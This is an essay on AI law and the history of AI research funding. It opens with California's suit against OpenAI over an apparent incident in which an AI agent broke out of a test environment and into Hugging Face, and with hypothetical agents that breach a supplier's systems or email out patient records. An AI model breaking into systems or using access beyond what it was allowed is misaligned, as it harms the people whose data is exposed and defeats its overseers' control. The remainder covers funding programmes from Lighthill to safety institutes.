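California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws but not SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is a section of the civil code, dating from 1872, that lets officials act against a public nuisance, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and put the public at risk, and he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

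The complaint rejects the view of AI agents on which the Stop Rogue AI Act is based. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The difference matters legally because the maker of an AI agent looks like another of its victims if the agent is treated as an outlaw, but is responsible for keeping it locked up if it is treated as hazardous equipment. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces.

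Neither law requires anyone to decide what counts as AI, so a wrong idea of AI cannot make their scope too narrow. But it is uncertain how courts will apply them. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had sold lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a maker of opioids. A company can't easily tell in advance how much monitoring would keep its tests from becoming a nuisance. Bonta also did not bring his case until four months after the break-in.

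Even a general law can apply only to a particular kind of wrongdoer. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face, Americans would probably expect an indictment. But prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI had intended the break-in. The act doesn't cover a break-in that a company's software commits without anyone's knowledge, although the company may still have to pay damages for carelessness.

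According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI when Bonta filed this suit, but those cases concerned ChatGPT's effect on children and vulnerable adults. Attorneys general were evidently still paying more attention to chatbots than to agents.

### Leaders change their tone

The break-in did not immediately change President Trump's view. The White House knew about it within days. An official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In early September, American officials were still urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI, Axios reported. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

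By early October Trump had announced a task force on superintelligence, and in November he made the remark about not minding guardrails. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The change was therefore mostly in tone. The incidents may have contributed to it, but so may the approaching elections and AI's unpopularity.

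The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in words, calling on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and incident disclosure. But he wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, so companies in Britain have no new duties for now.

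### What a law based on size leaves out

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 depend less on a particular idea of what AI is than most earlier laws do. Even if their drafters had thought only of chatbots, these laws would still cover the companies that make the most powerful agents, because the same companies make both. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach, using thresholds of money and computing power. The EU's stricter rules for large models do too, though lawyers dispute whether those rules apply to a model that escapes before it goes on sale.

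These laws largely don't apply to anyone but large developers. Suppose a firm with ten employees downloads a powerful, freely available model and turns it into an agent that looks for security flaws. The agent then breaks into the systems of a customer's supplier. SB 53 probably doesn't require the firm to report anything, because it has far less than $500 million in revenue and did not train the original model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But no sensible update would have covered a firm this small.

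These laws apply even less to a careless user. If a receptionist at a clinic connects an agent to the patient records and the agent emails them to the wrong people, the company that made the model may have done nothing wrong. Medical privacy law still applies to the clinic, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Most organisations that handle less sensitive data have weaker duties. The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at such problems, but a clinic with no federal contract could ignore its standards.

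A law that covered small firms and users directly would have to define an agent, and that definition would rest on an idea of what AI is. Warner's definition includes systems that act "according to preestablished rules", which could cover an ordinary program that pays bills on the first of the month. A narrower definition might leave out whatever replaces today's agents. A legislature could reasonably use size to decide who must have audits and prepare for emergencies. Everyone else could have a simpler duty that doesn't mention AI, such as reporting any serious unauthorised access by software they run.

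## Research money under successive names for AI

Governments have funded AI research under many names, including robotics, knowledge-based systems and AI safety. Ideas of what AI was at the time may have influenced this funding, but a government may also start a programme because the technology has improved or because another country has started one. Researchers who need money can also give their existing work a fashionable title.

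### Lighthill and the robots

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that Lighthill spent 39 days on it and charged £491.40. The council published his assessment with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

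Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- A was advanced automation, meaning machines for practical jobs such as reading print or assembling products.
- B was "building robots", which was supposed to form a bridge between the other two.
- C was computer-based research on the nervous system, including psychology.

Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device, with or without a body, that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. His definition covered chess programs and a much-admired program by Terry Winograd that discussed coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that chess counted as robot-building while a robot that packed parcels counted as automation.

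Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable though disappointing progress and that B had failed, mainly because of the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step must choose among a million sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve. Programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of one subject, and a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Lighthill expected the field to break up, with its useful parts joining engineering and biology.

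The picture of a robot certainly influenced Lighthill's argument, but it probably didn't decide his verdict. He mentioned Frankenstein and wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. But Agar shows that he believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that view would have disliked category B whatever it was called. Agar also shows that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs.

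Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. Sutherland argued that calling all of it robotics gave work on language and vision the bad reputation of robot arms. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Christopher Longuet-Higgins valued AI mainly for what it could explain about human thought and suggested the name "cognitive science". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill but called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities, too vague to have a policy about. Emily Bender made much the same complaint half a century later.

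British AI research continued, but the funding body lost confidence in it for almost a decade. Support revived through the Alvey Programme, a five-year computing programme named after John Alvey, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. The government contributed about £200 million from 1983. The programme's AI section was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

The work done under this safer name had some continuity with the old. A 1982 review co-written by Needham recommended more staff and better facilities for Edinburgh, where Michie's group had been. But the name also described a real technical change. Researchers were now building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and Lighthill had said that only programs full of human knowledge worked. The amount of funding had more to do with Japan, whose plans had alarmed British ministers.

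### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992. Its engineers tried to build computers that reason by logic, with many processors working at once. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250, it would have been little more than half as large, so foreigners who felt threatened by the project saw a smaller sum than the final dollar figure suggests.

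Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could be a single basis for designing both machines and software. Another assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, criticised the organisers for planning ten years of basic research as if it were industrial development, with fixed phases and milestones. Few commercial products followed. Watkins reproduces a June 1992 New York Times article that listed the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as one benefit of the project. Ishikawa's figure is lower, but companies lent their engineers for three years at a time, so many more than 100 could have worked on the project.

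The American answer was the Strategic Computing programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for risky research. It cost $1,000,417,775.68 from 1983 to 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to advance chips, computer design and AI software together until they produced "machine intelligence". His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for things they could use, so the plan promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

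The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) has figures that show how far the vehicle got.

| | Planned speed | Achieved speed |
|---|---|---|
| On roads, 1985 | Up to 10 km/h | 3 km/h on average, over 1 km |
| On roads, later | 80 km/h by 1990 | 20 km/h in 1987 |
| Across country | 5 km/h from 1987, 10 km/h by 1989 | 3.5 to 5 km/h in 1987 and 1988 |

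The vehicle completed about three-quarters of its cross-country runs, on routes its operators had chosen to avoid obstacles too small for it to detect. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. DARPA cancelled the project, but in 1991 a Carnegie Mellon University system trained to steer on examples of a person driving exceeded 80 km/h.

Expert systems also disappointed. Researchers hoped to build one general reasoning program and adapt it to many jobs, but could not get its parts to work together. Systems built for particular jobs did better. The navy got two useful planning programs, and supporters said that another, which planned military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid everything the programme spent on AI. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets.

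Rivalry with Japan helps explain why Congress provided the money, but Kahn had other reasons for requesting it. He believed that budget cuts in the mid-1970s had left talented computer researchers short of funds, and that the technology was ready for a large advance. Roland and Shiman describe the Japanese project as both a threat and a way to get funding. The driverless vehicle also helped win funding by giving Congress something to picture, though Kahn wanted the money for general research that had little to do with vehicles.

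### When machine intelligence became high performance computing

By the late 1980s DARPA could see that it would not achieve machine intelligence, and it moved the work towards "high performance computing". This shift is the best case for testing the renaming claim, because Roland and Shiman had unusual access to the agency's records and could compare what it funded before and after.

Some of the work continued under the new name. DARPA kept developing computers with large numbers of processors, managed the research with similar methods, and even reused the pyramid diagram it had used to explain Strategic Computing. But the machines were now for large scientific calculations instead of reasoning, and in 1991 the agency put software and AI in a separate office from hardware. For a time the budget kept the old title, Strategic Computing, while the research under it changed, which is the opposite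 of what the renaming claim predicts.

DARPA's research results explain the change better than a new picture of AI or a foreign announcement does. The computers had improved much faster than the reasoning software, and DARPA funded the work that was succeeding. It also had a reason to drop the old goal quietly, since it had promised Congress thinking machines. Roland and Shiman suspected that the programme had always been "a triumph of packaging over substance", though they also thought it had probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme.

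### From robotics to AI

Governments funded large programmes specifically for robotics in the 2010s. President Obama launched the US National Robotics Initiative (NRI) in 2011. The initiative invested over $250 million in more than 300 projects over 12 years, according to the *NRI Sunset Announcement* from the National Science Foundation, the main funder of American university computing research. The EU launched its equivalent, SPARC, in 2014. In its 2017 resolution the European Parliament asked for still more robotics money, but by then governments were starting to name their programmes after AI.

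| Programme | Started | Money |
|---|---|---|
| National Robotics Initiative (US) | 2011 | Over $250 million in 12 years |
| SPARC (EU) | 2014 | €700 million of public money to 2020 |
| National AI Research Institutes (US) | 2020 | About $500 million for the first 25, some of it from companies |
| AI, Data and Robotics Partnership (EU) | 2021 | €1.3 billion of public money to 2030 |

The European programmes offer a second test of renaming, and here "AI" seems to have been a new name for a merger, with hardly any new public money. Ufuk Avrupa's *Artificial intelligence, data and robotics*, a Turkish guide to EU research funding, traces the AI partnership to SPARC and a big data programme. The EU had promised about €500 million for big data, so the two older programmes had some €1.2 billion of public money between them. The AI partnership got €1.3 billion, for a longer period. The robotics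 association behind SPARC, euRobotics, helped to found the partnership, but CLAIRE reports that three associations of AI researchers were also founders, so roboticists had more people to share the money with.

But the EU also spent on AI outside these partnerships. In April 2018 the European Commission promised €1.5 billion for AI research from 2018 to 2020, about 70% more than before. Later totals are hard to compare because the label they use is so broad. For example, ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) describes two calls for proposals that also pay for robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, with more than €40 million for open internet software.

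American robotics funding did not take the new name. When the robotics initiative closed, the NSF continued to support the field through its Foundational Research in Robotics programme, so American roboticists evidently did not have to call their work AI to get money. The emphasis did change somewhat. The last version of the initiative, set out in NSF's *National Robotics Initiative 3.0* (2021), concentrated on integrating robotic technologies, while NSF's *Robotics* describes support for core advances.

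The European Commission used rivalry with other regions to argue for both robotics and AI, so rivalry is a poor explanation for Europe's switch from one to the other. The Commission's *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014) promised to raise Europe's share of the world robotics market to 42% and create 240,000 jobs. CNN Money's *Europe launches largest civilian robotics research program* reported that companies and research organisations would add €2.1 billion. In 2018, arguing for AI, the Commission complained that European companies invested far less in it than American or Asian ones.

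A technical advance explains the timing better than competition with China does. From 2012, neural networks trained on large amounts of data greatly improved software for recognising images and speech. The US government published a plan for AI research in October 2016, nine months before China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's plan therefore can't have prompted the American one, though it may have increased later budgets.

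The public's picture of AI is the weakest explanation for the switch. In the surveys of 2019 and 2020, "robot" was still one of the most common words people used for AI, yet governments were then moving money from programmes named for robots to programmes named for AI. The first American institutes worked on subjects such as farming, weather forecasting and chemistry, which few people would have associated with AI.

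### Money for fairness and safety

Research on fairness is different, because neither a technical advance nor a race with another country gives a government much reason to pay for it. In 2019 the NSF and Amazon each promised $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. These promises followed the stories about COMPAS and Amazon's own recruiting tool, so the new idea of AI as software that treats people unfairly probably did attract the money. But the sum was small, and half came from a company with an interest in the results. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that such arrangements let industry influence research on its own products.

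In 2023 the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put $20 million into an institute for trustworthy AI. In 2025, under the Trump administration, the NSF cancelled grants on diversity and misinformation, and *Wired* reported that NIST had removed the terms "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from its agreement with outside researchers.

Britain's AI safety programme changed its name three times in two years. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to make Britain competitive in the technology and ensure its safe use. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. By then its main job was testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, so the purpose of the money had changed too. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with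 freedom of speech. The work changed less this time. The institute still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, though it also gained a team on criminal misuse.

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with about $10 million for the first year. In June 2025, partly because of rivalry with other countries, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on foreign models, including Chinese ones.

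ChatGPT offers an unusual chance to separate the effect of a new idea of AI from that of a technical advance. Specialists recognised GPT-3 as a large advance in 2020, but no government founded a safety institute in response. ChatGPT used an improved model from the same family and made the technology familiar to the public. The British money came within five months, which suggests that public familiarity mattered. However, OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and Britain first presented the money partly as a way to compete.

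### What researchers asked for

In 1973 Sutherland and Michie asked for steady support for basic AI research and for access to the PDP-10, an American computer that could run the software American laboratories had written. Sutherland wanted five to seven years of generous funding for anyone capable of a real contribution. Britain did not attempt another major AI programme until 1982. Lighthill's forecast was right for the twentieth century, when nobody built a broadly capable general-purpose system. But the research he dismissed as robot-building included work on conversation in ordinary language, which is how most people now use AI.

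Networking was the clearest omission from Strategic Computing. Kahn, who had helped to design the internet, considered it central to the plan, but a colleague kept it out of the programme until the late 1980s. DARPA went on funding networks separately, but by then the NSF had taken the lead. The omission does not seem to have resulted from any idea of what AI is, because the people who ran the programme understood networks very well.

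Funding for research on the safety of general-purpose systems came later. In a 2015 open letter, thousands of people called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Safety and security was one of the seven strategies in the American research plan of 2016. But the NSF did not open a programme specifically for the safety of learning systems until 2023, when it offered $20 million, a quarter of it from the charity Open Philanthropy.

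That October, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The public sums were small by that standard. The institute for trustworthy AI received about 4% of the money for the first 25 American institutes, although others also did some work on safety. In 2025 Britain's security institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Two years earlier, the government had committed £225 million to a single AI supercomputer, though safety researchers can use it too.

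European budgets for 2026 are harder to judge, because "trustworthy" can describe almost any project. According to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025), the EU set aside €90 million for trustworthy AI in science, out of €14 billion for research of all kinds. The money is for applying AI in areas such as advanced materials, so a laboratory could use it to design a better battery without studying how a general-purpose model might escape control.

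At first, funders may not have been able to spend a third of their budgets well on safety, because few researchers specialised in it. Sutherland faced the same difficulty in 1972. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because Britain had too few first-class people in basic AI. He proposed funding students first and sending the best to train in American laboratories.
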